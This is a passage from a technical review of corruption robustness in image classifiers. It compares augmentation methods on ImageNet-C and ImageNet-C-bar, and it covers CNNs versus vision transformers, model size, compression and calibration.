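Nearly three quarters of the gain from training on speckle noise is on the three noise corruptions, and there is no gain on fog, brightness or zoom blur. AugMix's gains are spread more evenly across corruptions. DeepAugment does better than AugMix on noise and weather but worse on motion blur and zoom blur, which helps explain why the two work so well together.

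AugMix helps with blur even though none of its edits blurs a picture on its own. Averaging several slightly shifted or rotated copies smears the edges. Modas and colleagues showed that mixing PRIME's pixel shifts produces pictures that look like zoom blur, and mixing its colour changes produces pictures that look like noise.

The PRIME paper also measured how close the training pictures come to the test corruptions. For each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, it made 100 altered versions and used a separate network to find the one most similar to each of the picture's 75 corrupted copies. The average distance, in thousandths, was 25.4 for the clean pictures, 17.5 for AugMix and 7.7 for PRIME. PRIME also has a lower mCE than AugMix. Its closeness to the test corruptions explains much of its success, but also suggests that gains may shrink on corruptions unlike anything in training.

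### Cleaning the picture first

Another approach is to repair the picture before the network classifies it. Hendrycks and Dietterich lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 74.5 with histogram equalisation, which spreads out a picture's brightness values to cover more of the range from dark to light. Their version does this separately in small regions and limits the increase in contrast, because an unlimited increase would amplify noise. The improvement was slight, but it covered nearly all corruption types, and clean error also fell, from 23.87% to 23.55%.

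The paper's noise-removal filter, which raised the mCE to 82.1, was non-local means, which replaces each pixel with an average of pixels whose surroundings look similar. The filter's strength depends on an estimate of the noise in each picture, so a picture without noise should pass through almost unchanged. In practice, the filter probably still blurred such pictures a little. Only three of the 15 corruption types are noise, so a slight blur on the other twelve can cancel a large gain on those three.

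### What it costs

Augmentation does not always reduce clean accuracy. On ImageNet, AugMix and PRIME both made ResNet-50 slightly more accurate on clean pictures, while Stylized-ImageNet and VITA each raised clean error by 1.5 points. A final round of training on ordinary pictures restored the stylised network's clean accuracy but removed most of its gain in robustness. Lopes and colleagues list the resulting mCE as 73.8, against 75.3 for their baseline.

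The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the dataset. On the 100-class subset of ImageNet, PRIME lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 88.0% to 85.9%. Modas and colleagues trained the network repeatedly, varying the strength of the transformations. Stronger transformations improved accuracy on corrupted images and lowered clean accuracy, but beyond a certain strength both declined.

Altering the images adds modestly to training time. On the 100-class subset, training took 1.20 times as long with AugMix as with standard training, and 1.27 times as long with PRIME. These figures probably exclude the consistency loss, which makes the network process three versions of every picture instead of one. Modas and colleagues left this loss out when training with PRIME on the full ImageNet, to reduce computation.

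DeepAugment has to prepare and store its distorted copies in advance, and PRIME can also work that way. With one stored PRIME copy per picture and the same total number of training steps, a ResNet-18 reached about 65% accuracy on corrupted pictures from the 100-class subset. Accuracy was 67.2% with four copies and 68.8% with fresh alterations throughout training, compared with 49.7% for standard training.

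## Do the gains hold for corruptions outside the benchmark?

Most of the augmentation methods that lower mCE keep the 15 benchmark corruptions out of training. When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced DeepAugment, they noted that its distortions and those of AugMix do not overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argued in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that excluding these corruptions does much less to keep the test independent of training than it seems to.

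In a simple first test, they trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with a single type of edit, overlaying several randomly edited copies of each picture as AugMix does. They then tested the networks on motion blur, which none had trained on. Networks trained on geometric edits such as shifts did much better than a network trained on clean pictures, while networks trained on colour edits did no better. Overlaid shifted copies look like a blurred picture, so the rule excluded motion blur itself but allowed training on something very similar.

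If resemblances like this explain the gains on ImageNet-C, the gains may not extend to corruptions that don't resemble anything in training. To test this, Mintun and colleagues needed a way to measure resemblance.

### The distance from training to test

Comparing pixel values would not work, because two samples of the same noise look alike but differ at almost every pixel. Mintun and colleagues compared what happens inside a classifier instead. They took a network with ordinary CIFAR-10 training and recorded its last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which it computes its class scores. Let $\hat f(x)$ be that list for a picture x. They describe a transform t, which can be an augmentation or a corruption, by the average change it makes to the list:

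$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big].$$

Two transforms are similar if these average changes are close together.

An augmentation method produces many different transforms, however, and a corruption also varies at random. An obvious way to compare them is to average each one and take the distance between the two averages. Let $\mu_a$ be the average of $f$ over the alterations that the augmentation method produces, and $\mu_c$ its average over random versions of the corruption. The distance is then

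$$d_{\text{avg}}=\|\mu_a-\mu_c\|.$$

To show that this measure fails, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. If a share q of the training alterations are impulse noise, the distance between the training and test averages is 1 − q times the distance between the averages for impulse noise and motion blur. It therefore grows steadily as q falls, reaching 90% of its maximum at q = 10%. But the error on impulse noise stayed low until q was almost zero, probably because networks can learn a great deal from rare examples. The measure also penalises methods that cover many kinds of alteration, although networks need that variety to cope with unknown corruptions.

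Their own measure, minimal sample distance, uses the nearest alteration instead of the average one:

$$d_{\text{MSD}}=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\|f(a)-\mu_c\|.$$

Here $\mathbb{A}$ is a random sample of alterations from the augmentation method; the experiments used 100,000. The measure is the distance between the corruption's average effect and the closest effect of any single sampled alteration. In the mixture experiment, both this distance and the error stayed low until the noise had almost disappeared from training.

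To see whether the measure predicts error more generally, Mintun and colleagues took nine basic edits from AugMix, five geometric and four affecting colour. They trained a network with each of the 512 subsets of these edits and measured its error on every CIFAR-10-C corruption. For each corruption, they computed the rank correlation between distance and error, which is 1 if a more distant augmentation scheme always has a higher error and 0 if the two are unrelated. It was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions and reached 0.90 for impulse noise. The exceptions were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27).

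Published methods mostly followed the same trend. Patch Gaussian was close to the noise corruptions and to glass blur, which resembles noise because it shuffles nearby pixels. AutoAugment was close to contrast changes and defocus blur, but its distance from fog did not predict its error on fog.

A correlation could have another cause, since schemes with more edits are also more varied, so Mintun and colleagues ran a second experiment that kept the type of edit fixed. They drew 100,000 AugMix edits, sorted them by distance from the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and trained networks on small subsets. About 1,000 random edits were enough to match full AugMix, which normally produces about 5 million. When training used only the nearest edits, about 100 were enough to beat full AugMix, though only by about one percentage point. Training on the most distant edits gave results about five points worse.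 Resemblance therefore matters, but a network needs only a few similar examples, so a method can cover many kinds of corruption.

### Ten unfamiliar corruptions

Mintun and colleagues then built ImageNet-C-bar (written with a bar over the C), a benchmark of corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, and kept them weak enough for people to recognise the pictures. From these they drew 100,000 candidate benchmarks of ten corruptions each. They considered only candidates on which a network with standard training had about the same average error as on ImageNet-C. Otherwise the search for dissimilar corruptions might have picked the most destructive ones, because badly damaged pictures tend to be far from everything else.

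For each candidate, Mintun and colleagues measured how far each new corruption was from the nearest one in ImageNet-C. They used the distance between averages here because they were comparing single corruptions. The ten corruptions that added most to the total distance became ImageNet-C-bar. They fixed this procedure before looking at how any augmentation method scored, so they did not choose corruptions to make particular methods fail.

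The next table gives average corruption errors for ResNet-50s, with every corruption applied in memory. The share kept is the reduction in error on C-bar divided by the reduction on ImageNet-C.

| Training method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
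| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix are nearly tied on ImageNet-C, but AugMix is 4.2 points better on C-bar. Patch Gaussian lowered the error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on C-bar. The methods that use a wide variety of edits kept over half of their gains on C-bar. The fractions kept by ANT, DeepAugment and the combination are less exact because Mintun and colleagues tested released networks whose training settings differed from those of the standard network.

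The averages also hide large differences between the ten corruptions, as these error rates for six of them show.

| Corruption | Standard | Patch Gaussian | AugMix | DeepAugment and AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue noise sample | 68.6% | 60.3% | 43.2% | 34.9% |
| Single-frequency noise | 79.0% | 76.7% | 67.4% | 48.0% |
| Concentric sine waves | 84.7% | 82.1% | 76.3% | 69.7% |
| Plasma noise | 71.7% | 74.1% | 72.2% | 67.9% |
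| Checkerboard | 49.4% | 48.5% | 46.1% | 49.8% |
| Inverse sparkles | 76.7% | 76.5% | 76.4% | 74.3% |

Blue noise, single-frequency noise and sine waves account for about 85% of both the total gain from AugMix and the total gain from combining it with DeepAugment. On the other seven corruptions, AugMix lowers the error by about one point on average and the combination by about two.

Blue noise may not belong among the unfamiliar corruptions. It scatters dark pixels where impulse noise scatters bright ones, and Mintun and colleagues suspect that their measure overstated the difference between the two. They also calculated the errors without blue noise and the checkerboard, which would be 57.4% for the standard network, 57.3% for AutoAugment, 57.2% for Patch Gaussian and 54.3% for AugMix. They chose which two corruptions to leave out after seeing the results, and leaving out a pair on which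 the methods do badly would make the gains look larger. Two of the ten corruptions can therefore decide whether a method seems to work.

### Is C-bar simply harder?

Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation. If C-bar were harder in general, all five should have done worse on it.

| Network | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
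| ResNeXt-101, pretrained on web pictures | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| ResNeSt-50 | 44.4% | 41.6% |
| ViT-S, a small vision transformer | 44.5% | 41.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.7% | 53.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 with Noisy Student training | 52.1% | 52.2% |

Three did better on C-bar, one did about as well and one did slightly worse. This supports the view that the augmentation methods do worse on C-bar because its corruptions are unfamiliar, but it does not show that other methods keep their gains. Two of the networks have the same design, but only one was trained with Noisy Student. Its error was 3.6 points lower than the other's on ImageNet-C and 1.2 points lower on C-bar, so about a third of the gain remained. The two networks may differ in other training details, and Noisy Student also uses augmentation, as Mintun and colleagues acknowledge.

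Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, offer a rival explanation that does not depend on resemblance to the test corruptions. They argue that augmentation helps when it sometimes produces images very close to the originals, because this steers training towards a flat minimum, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. They also prove a bound on error under unfamiliar conditions that is tighter for such augmentations. However, the bound includes a term for the difference between the training and test distributions. Heavy noise produces images that almost never occur among clean photographs, which pushes this term close to its maximum of 1, and a bound above 1 is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

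Their experiments partly support the idea. DeepAugment produced almost no near-copies on CIFAR-10 and did not help there, but on ImageNet it produced many and lowered ImageNet-C error from 69.4% to 56.7%. Closeness to the original may well matter, but it does not explain why DeepAugment loses 42% of its gain on C-bar.

### Covering part of the picture

Laugros and colleagues looked for gaps in ImageNet-C by training on corruptions instead of measuring distances. They used their overlapping score to compare other corruptions, including shearing, rain and coarser pixel values, with all 15 ImageNet-C types, and found two that overlap with none of the 15. One is a grey border 10 to 45 pixels wide. The other, which they call obstruction, is a grey square 50 to 120 pixels wide. The largest square covers 29% of a standard 224×224-pixel image.

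| Network | Border, corruption error | Obstruction, corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 53 | 63 |
| AugMix | 50 | 63 |
| Trained partly on stylised pictures | 56 | 69 |
| ANT | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 60 | 72 |

DeepAugment had the lowest error of the five on the ImageNet-C corruptions and the highest on both of these. A second team, using a different method, found much the same weakness with the checkerboard corruption in C-bar, which also covers parts of the picture. On that corruption, AugMix had a lower error (46.1%) than standard training (49.4%), while training on stylised pictures (52.8%), DeepAugment (53.9%) and ANT (56.9%) had higher errors.

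AugMix may avoid it because shifting or rotating a picture leaves blank areas at the edges, so the network has seen missing regions in training. Mintun and colleagues suggest this explanation for AutoAugment, which has the lowest checkerboard error, 43.8%.

The overlapping score directly tests whether training on one corruption helps with another, and it would probably have revealed the resemblance between blue noise and impulse noise. But it requires a lot of computation. Scoring the 15 ImageNet-C types against each other took 30 trained networks and two weeks on one graphics processor. Laugros and colleagues propose adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it overlaps with none of those already in it. This would stop several similar noises from dominating the average, but the benchmark would then give rare kinds of damage the same weight as common ones.

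*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) shows that corruptions with the same name can differ. For example, the "Gaussian blur" in the ImageNet-C code and the one in a set of distortions made for image-quality research have different settings, so the same severity number stands for different amounts of blur. The paper classifies each degradation by where it arises (the environment, the sensor and lens, the processing software, or transmission) and by its visible effect, with blocked parts of the picture as a separate effect. Sorting a benchmark this way can reveal missing kinds of damage before anyone trains a network, but it cannot show whether robustness to one kind carries over to another.

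### A test set for the corruptions themselves

Machine learning researchers normally keep a validation set, separate from the training and test sets, to help them choose between versions of a method. Mintun and colleagues apply the same idea to image alterations, comparing augmentations to the training set and corruptions to the test set.

ImageNet-C has millions of images, but they cover only 15 corruption types, and several methods combine only about ten basic edits. Both sets are very small when counted by type rather than by image. A team that tries many versions of a method and publishes the one with the lowest mCE has fitted its choice to those 15 types, even if no network trained on them. Mintun and colleagues therefore call for separate validation and test corruptions that are unlike each other.

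Mintun and colleagues consider the four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for validation too similar to the 15 test corruptions to be suitable for that purpose. Speckle noise, for example, looks much like the three noise types in the test, and Gaussian blur looks much like defocus blur, so tuning on the extra corruptions is close to tuning on the test.

C-bar will stop being a fair test if researchers tune their methods on it, though they could generate a new set with the same procedure. The procedure also selects corruptions for being unfamiliar, whether or not cameras produce them, and some, such as concentric sine waves, are rare in photographs. The low share for Patch Gaussian shows that its ImageNet-C score overstates its general robustness, but its gain on noise is real. A method that helps only with noise may still suit someone who runs a camera in the dark.

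Similar problems arise well beyond image corruption. In *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) define specification overfitting as improving a measurable stand-in for a goal, such as a robustness score, at the expense of the goal itself or of performance on the main task. They surveyed 74 papers from 2018 to mid-2023 that used such measures. Of these, 62 tried to improve the measure, and 59 gave no advice on how developers should use it.

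### Held-out corruptions in recent papers

Researchers now test on held-out corruptions fairly often, but not routinely. This is a rough estimate based on nine papers from 2025 and 2026 that tested training or repair methods on corrupted images. Nine papers are too few to give a reliable rate.

Four of them report results on C-bar: the two papers by Yang and colleagues, on replacing fragile filters and on freezing or resetting early layers; Yoo and Yoon's paper; and *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025). Yoo and Yoon test on C-bar only with the small CIFAR images, and their figures are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. They report 8.1% error on the CIFAR-10 version of C-bar for an ordinary network, while Mintun and colleagues measured 27.1% for a network of the same design.

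A fifth paper, *BIRD* (2025), transfers robustness from one network to another. It trains the first network on all 15 main corruptions and tests the second on the four official validation corruptions, which it calls held out.

The other four papers measure corruption robustness only on the original benchmark or its smaller versions. They are Raj and Gandhi's study of training on blurred pictures first, *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025), *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) and *AR2* (2025). *AR2* includes a kind of transfer test, since it repairs a network for one corruption at a time and then checks the others. On ImageNet-C, robustness to the others held steady or improved in 138 of 210 cases and fell in the rest, about a third, even though many of the 15 corruption types overlap.

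Where papers report C-bar, the gains on it often differ from those on ImageNet-C. The filter-replacing method lowered a ResNet-50's mCE by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.2 on C-bar, from 79.4 to 78.2. Added to AugMix, it improved the ImageNet-C score from 72.8 to 68.1 but slightly worsened the C-bar score, from 74.8 to 75.4. On ConvNeXt-base, however, the two gains were almost equal, at 2.9 and 3.0 points.

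In their work on early layers, Yang and colleagues combined their two methods with five standard training techniques on the full ImageNet. All ten combinations improved the score on ImageNet-C, but six worsened it on C-bar. Both papers average their results over four benchmarks, which makes such losses easy to miss. Besides ImageNet-C itself, one of the four applies the same 15 corruptions to newer photographs, so half of the average depends on those 15 types.

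The original benchmark can also understate how much a method helps. Siedel and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with random erasing, which blanks out part of each training picture. Accuracy rose by only 1.3 points on the 15 original corruptions but by 7.9 points on C-bar. Mixing pairs of training pictures raised it by 3.1 and 9.8 points, respectively. A team that tested only on the original corruptions would probably have dropped both methods.

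Siedel and colleagues also trained networks partly on pictures from an image generator, which add new examples of each class instead of distorting the old ones. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy rose by 8.8 points on the original corruptions and by 8.9 points on C-bar. Accuracy on clean pictures rose by 11.4 points, so the networks may simply have become better classifiers. With AugMix, accuracy rose by 11.5 points on the original corruptions but by only 3.0 on C-bar.

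## How much do architecture and model size matter?

Like data augmentation, changing a network's design can improve robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich found in 2019 that some designs, such as DenseNet and ResNeXt, improved accuracy on corrupted pictures by more than their clean accuracy would suggest. In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, so later layers can reuse simple features such as edges. In a ResNeXt, each block runs many small paths in parallel and adds up their results.

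| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 | 58.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 | 56.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 | 52.4 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 | 46.9 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 | 43.2 |

DenseNet-121 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images but has a lower mCE, so accuracy on clean images cannot explain its advantage. Larger versions did better still, with DenseNet-161 lowering clean error by 2.7 points and mCE by 7.0 compared with DenseNet-121. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggested that extra capacity and redundancy keep large networks more stable on corrupted images.

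Multigrid and MSDNet, two designs that process coarse and fine versions of the picture side by side in every layer, had mCEs of 73.3 and 73.6. Both had a clean error of 24.6%, slightly higher than ResNet-50's. Multigrid was especially good on noise. Neither design made predictions noticeably steadier on ImageNet-P.

### The same network with better training

Training recipes, which set the number of epochs, the optimizer, and the augmentations, have improved a great deal since 2019. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, a more recently trained ResNet-50 has an mCE of 67.98, compared with 76.7 in 2019. That 8.7-point improvement is about as large as the 2019 gap between ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50.

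Their ResNeXt-50 improved only on clean images. Its accuracy there rose from 77.1% in 2019 to 79.7%, but its mCE got slightly worse, at 69.75. ResNeXt therefore no longer beats ResNet at this size, and a recipe that raises accuracy on clean images may not improve it on corrupted ones.

Yang and colleagues report results for the same architectures under older and modern training recipes. The modern recipe raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 75.7% to 80.7% and lowered its mCE from 76.7 to 66.5. For MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, mCE barely changed, from 86.2 to 86.1.

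Modern recipes often include strong augmentations such as RandAugment, which applies random edits, some of which change contrast or brightness as ImageNet-C does. This overlap with the test may explain part of the gain. It cannot explain the whole gain, because ResNet-50 gained even more on the unfamiliar corruptions of C-bar, where its mCE fell from 79.4 to 66.1. MobileNetV2 also improved on C-bar, from 86.4 to 82.0.

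### Transformers against convolutional networks

Vision transformers became competitive with convolutional networks around 2020, and in 2021 several teams compared how robust the two are to corruption. They reached different conclusions, largely because they controlled for different factors.

*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli et al., 2021) compared the average accuracy of transformers and ResNets of many sizes on the 15 standard ImageNet-C corruptions and the four extra ones. The models were pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. With 1.3 million, the large transformer ViT-L/16 classified 49.3% of corrupted images correctly, compared with 53.4% for ResNet-101x3, a ResNet-101 three times as wide. With 300 million, the transformer was more accurate, at 76.1% compared with 69.2%.

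Bhojanapalli and colleagues concluded that transformers are at least as robust as ResNets when pretrained on enough data, but less robust than ResNets of comparable size otherwise. Their results only partly support the second claim. Even with the smallest training set, the 86-million-parameter ViT-B/16 had 52.2% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 51.1% for a ResNet with 207 million parameters, although the ViT's accuracy on clean images was two points lower.

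Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, compared transformers with BiT, a family of enlarged ResNets, with both pretrained on the same larger version of ImageNet. ViT-L/16 had an mCE of 45.5, while a BiT network with more parameters had 58.3, although their clean accuracies were similar (85.2% and 84.7%). At the highest severity, the transformers did better on every kind of corruption except contrast.

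Paul and Chen credited the transformers' robustness to good pretraining and self-attention, the weighting between a transformer's patches. But the two families were also trained differently. The transformers used another optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Either could have contributed to the gap.

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, tried to separate the effect of the training recipe from that of the architecture. They trained DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters, and ResNet-50, with 25 million, on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs, and the two reached almost the same clean accuracy. They then trained ResNet-50 with parts of the transformer's recipe, including RandAugment and Mixup, which blends two images and their labels.

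| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Average corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, its usual recipe | 76.9% | 57.9% |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S's recipe | 76.3% | 55.6% |
| ResNet-50, best mix of recipes | 75.7% | 52.3% |
| ResNet-50, learning from DeiT-S | 76.7% | 54.2% |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 48.0% |

Bai and colleagues call the last column mCE, but the values look like plain average errors.

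On ImageNet-C, the best recipe removed more than half of the gap (5.6 of 9.9 points), though it also lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy somewhat. Their conclusion that architecture was the key and the recipe had only subtle effects is therefore too strong for ImageNet-C.

Better evidence that architecture matters comes from distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's class probabilities. A ResNet-50 taught by DeiT-S remained 6.2 points worse than its teacher. With the roles swapped, DeiT-S had an error of 49.3%, compared with 55.6% for its ResNet-50 teacher. DeiT-S also kept its advantage when training was extended to 300 epochs, with an error of 42.8%, against 45.8% for a ResNet-101 with about the same clean accuracy and twice as many parameters.

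### Which part of the transformer helps?

A transformer differs from a ResNet in many ways besides attention. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) added some of these other transformer features to convolutional networks and trained every network with the same 300-epoch recipe. One feature was a first layer that processes the image in separate patches, whereas a ResNet's first layer uses overlapping 7×7-pixel filters. The next table shows the effect of this change on one modified ResNet.

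| Network | Clean accuracy | Average corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Modified ResNet, usual first layer | 80.0% | 47.7% |
| Same, 4×4 patches | 80.2% | 48.8% |
| Same, 8×8 patches | 79.8% | 45.4% |
| Same, 16×16 patches | 77.9% | 42.5% |
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 42.8% |

The largest patches closed the gap without attention, but lowered clean accuracy by two points. In three of the four modified ResNets tested, corruption error fell steadily as the first filter covered more pixels. This fits the frequency explanation, because a larger filter can average out more fine noise.

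In tests by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, ViT-B did better with 16-pixel patches than with 32-pixel ones, but the smaller patches require about four times as much computation because there are more of them to process.

Larger filters in the later layers also helped, up to a point. Removing some of the activation functions, the simple non-linear steps between layers, helped or hurt depending on which one was kept. In the network from the table, keeping only the first of three in each block lowered corruption error from 47.7% to 46.4%, while keeping only the third raised it to 59.5%. Wang, Bai and colleagues combined all the changes in a convolutional network with an error of 42.3%, slightly lower than DeiT-S's, which shows that attention is not necessary for this level of robustness.

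Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, reached a similar conclusion, finding no clear winner between two families of transformers and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows many design choices from transformers. However, they tested on unusual photographs, drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, so their result does not settle the question for noise or blur.

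Pinto and colleagues criticised earlier studies for comparing transformers with old or simple convolutional networks. They also objected that Bai and colleagues had shortened DeiT-S's training and dropped some of its techniques, which made it less accurate. The second objection does not apply to the 300-epoch runs. Pinto and colleagues also argue that parameter counts are a poor way to match networks. ViT-L/16 and ViT-L/32 each have about 305 million parameters, but ViT-L/16 needs about 61 billion operations per picture and ViT-L/32 about 15 billion.

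One of their experiments tested whether attention keeps a network from relying on easy shortcuts. They fine-tuned networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, where either half alone was enough to predict the label. Accuracy stayed above 95% when they randomised the photographs but fell to about 50%, which is chance for two classes, when they randomised the digits. Transformers and convolutional networks both relied almost entirely on the digit, the simpler half.

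Some designs with attention still lead on ImageNet-C among networks trained only on ImageNet. MViTv2-B, a transformer in the survey, has a clean accuracy of 84.2% and an mCE of 44.5, while Yang and colleagues report 84.0% and 53.6 for ConvNeXt-base. The two may differ in training as well as design, so the comparison does not show that attention is responsible. The division between convolutional networks and transformers is also not clear-cut. The survey lists CoAtNet as convolutional although it has attention layers, and MaxViT as a transformer although it has convolutions.

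### Returns from size

Wang and colleagues plotted the mCE of 35 networks against their number of parameters. mCE fell roughly in a straight line up to about 100 million parameters and improved very little beyond that. Some of the 35 networks were pretrained on a larger dataset, but those in the next table were trained only on ImageNet. The table's last column gives calibration error relative to AlexNet's.

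| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | mCE | Relative calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeNeXt-S | 5.6 | 80.0% | 61.2 | 0.67 |
| EdgeNeXt-B | 18.5 | 83.0% | 53.2 | 0.94 |
| DenseNet-201 | 20.0 | 76.9% | 71.4 | 1.24 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 80.1% | 68.0 | 1.14 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 28.6 | 81.9% | 55.5 | 1.35 |
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 81.9% | 56.7 | 0.92 |
| MViTv2-B | 51.5 | 84.2% | 44.5 | 1.01 |
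| ResNet-152 | 60.2 | 82.6% | 57.0 | 0.93 |
| VOLO-D3 | 86.3 | 85.2% | 46.9 | 1.73 |
| MaxViT-L | 211.8 | 84.9% | 46.0 | 0.98 |
| MViTv2-L | 218.0 | 85.1% | 41.9 | 1.45 |
| VOLO-D5 | 295.5 | 86.1% | 42.9 | 2.28 |

Going from EdgeNeXt-S to EdgeNeXt-B adds 13 million parameters and lowers mCE by 8 points, while going from VOLO-D3 to VOLO-D5 adds 209 million and lowers it by 4. mCE also varies widely among networks of similar size, ranging from 53.2 to 71.4 for those with 18 to 29 million parameters. That range is much larger than the 2.6-point difference between MViTv2-B and MViTv2-L, which has four times as many parameters. Someone choosing a network would do better to pick a good design and training recipe first and consider size afterwards.

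Bai and colleagues used one recipe for all their 300-epoch runs, and average corruption error fell with depth, from 50.3% for ResNet-50 to 45.8% for ResNet-101 and 40.8% for ResNet-200. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, ResNet-152 has a slightly worse mCE than ResNet-101, 56.95 against 56.65. But they tested networks that others had already trained, and the recipes may differ, so the gap may not be due to depth.

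Adding depth also seems to take less computation than adding width for a similar gain in robustness. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues used their smallest training set, ResNet-50 classified 46.1% of corrupted images correctly. Doubling its depth raised this to 50.2%, and tripling its width raised it to 51.1%. By Paul and Chen's counts for the same designs, doubling the depth roughly doubles the computation, while tripling the width increases it about ninefold.

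The gains in robustness from larger models also level off in object detection. *Robust Onion* (2026) compares detectors that find objects from a written description, and groups them by backbone, the main network that extracts features from the image. Detectors with similar backbones were about equally robust to noise, with three exceptions among 23, even when the rest of their designs differed. Larger backbones were almost always more robust, but among the large ones size mattered little. The paper recommends Swin-B, a transformer, when computing power is limited, because it was nearly as robust as one backbone twice its size and another four times its size.

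### Small and compressed networks

Phones, cameras and robots often need small networks. Yang and colleagues tested several on a 100-class version of ImageNet. MobileViT-S and ViT-Tiny had similar clean accuracy (85.4% and 84.5%) but mCEs of 88.8 and 76.2, so clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness when choosing between small networks.

Developers can also shrink a trained network by quantisation, which stores its numbers with fewer bits, or by pruning, which deletes parameters that contribute little. *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (2025) summarises earlier ImageNet experiments in which networks with fewer bits resisted adversarial attacks better but natural corruptions worse. *Recti-Q* (2026), which studies vision networks for robots, reports that quantisation reduces robustness even when clean accuracy stays the same. The usual remedies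 need the full training set and compute-intensive retraining, which removes much of the appeal of compressing a finished network.

Pruning may have a different effect. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which networks with many parameters removed were more robust to corruption than the full networks. Compression does not always reduce robustness, so developers need to test each method on corrupted images.

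### Does the network know when it is wrong?

A classifier also gives a probability for its chosen label, called its confidence. A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right on about 80% of the pictures to which it gives 80% confidence. This matters when a system passes uncertain cases to a person, because an overconfident network would fail to flag many of its mistakes.

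Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. Researchers sort N predictions into groups by confidence, and compute

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\big|,$$

where n_b is the number of predictions in group b, acc(b) is the share that are right and conf(b) is their average confidence. Suppose a network gives 90% confidence to 60 of 100 pictures and gets 45 of those right, an accuracy of 75%. It gives 50% confidence to the other 40 and gets 20 right. The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 percentage points.

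Wang and colleagues divided each network's expected calibration error by AlexNet's for each corruption type and averaged the ratios. On ImageNet-C, 18 of the 24 networks trained only on ImageNet scored above 1, so they were worse calibrated than AlexNet. VOLO-D5 had the second-lowest mean corruption error of the 24 but the worst calibration, at 2.28. The tiny EdgeNeXt-S had the best calibration, at 0.67.

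Being worse calibrated than AlexNet does not necessarily mean being badly calibrated. AlexNet classifies only about a fifth of ImageNet-C correctly, but a network that is usually wrong can still be well calibrated if its confidence is low. The ratio of VOLO-D5's ECE to AlexNet's also doesn't show how large either error is. If AlexNet's ECE were 5 points, VOLO-D5's would be about 11, and if AlexNet's were 10, VOLO-D5's would be about 23. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence either, and only overconfidence is dangerous in a system that relies on its confidence to decide when to ask for help.

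A model can be both robust and well calibrated. MaxViT-L has an mCE of 46.0 and a calibration ratio of 0.98, and MViTv2-B has 44.5 and 1.01. Neither convolutional networks nor transformers have a consistent advantage in calibration. Pinto and colleagues found that their most accurate convolutional network was better calibrated than their most accurate transformer on ordinary ImageNet images, but no network was best in all their tests under distribution shift.

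## Does web-scale pretraining bring robustness, or has the model already seen the test?

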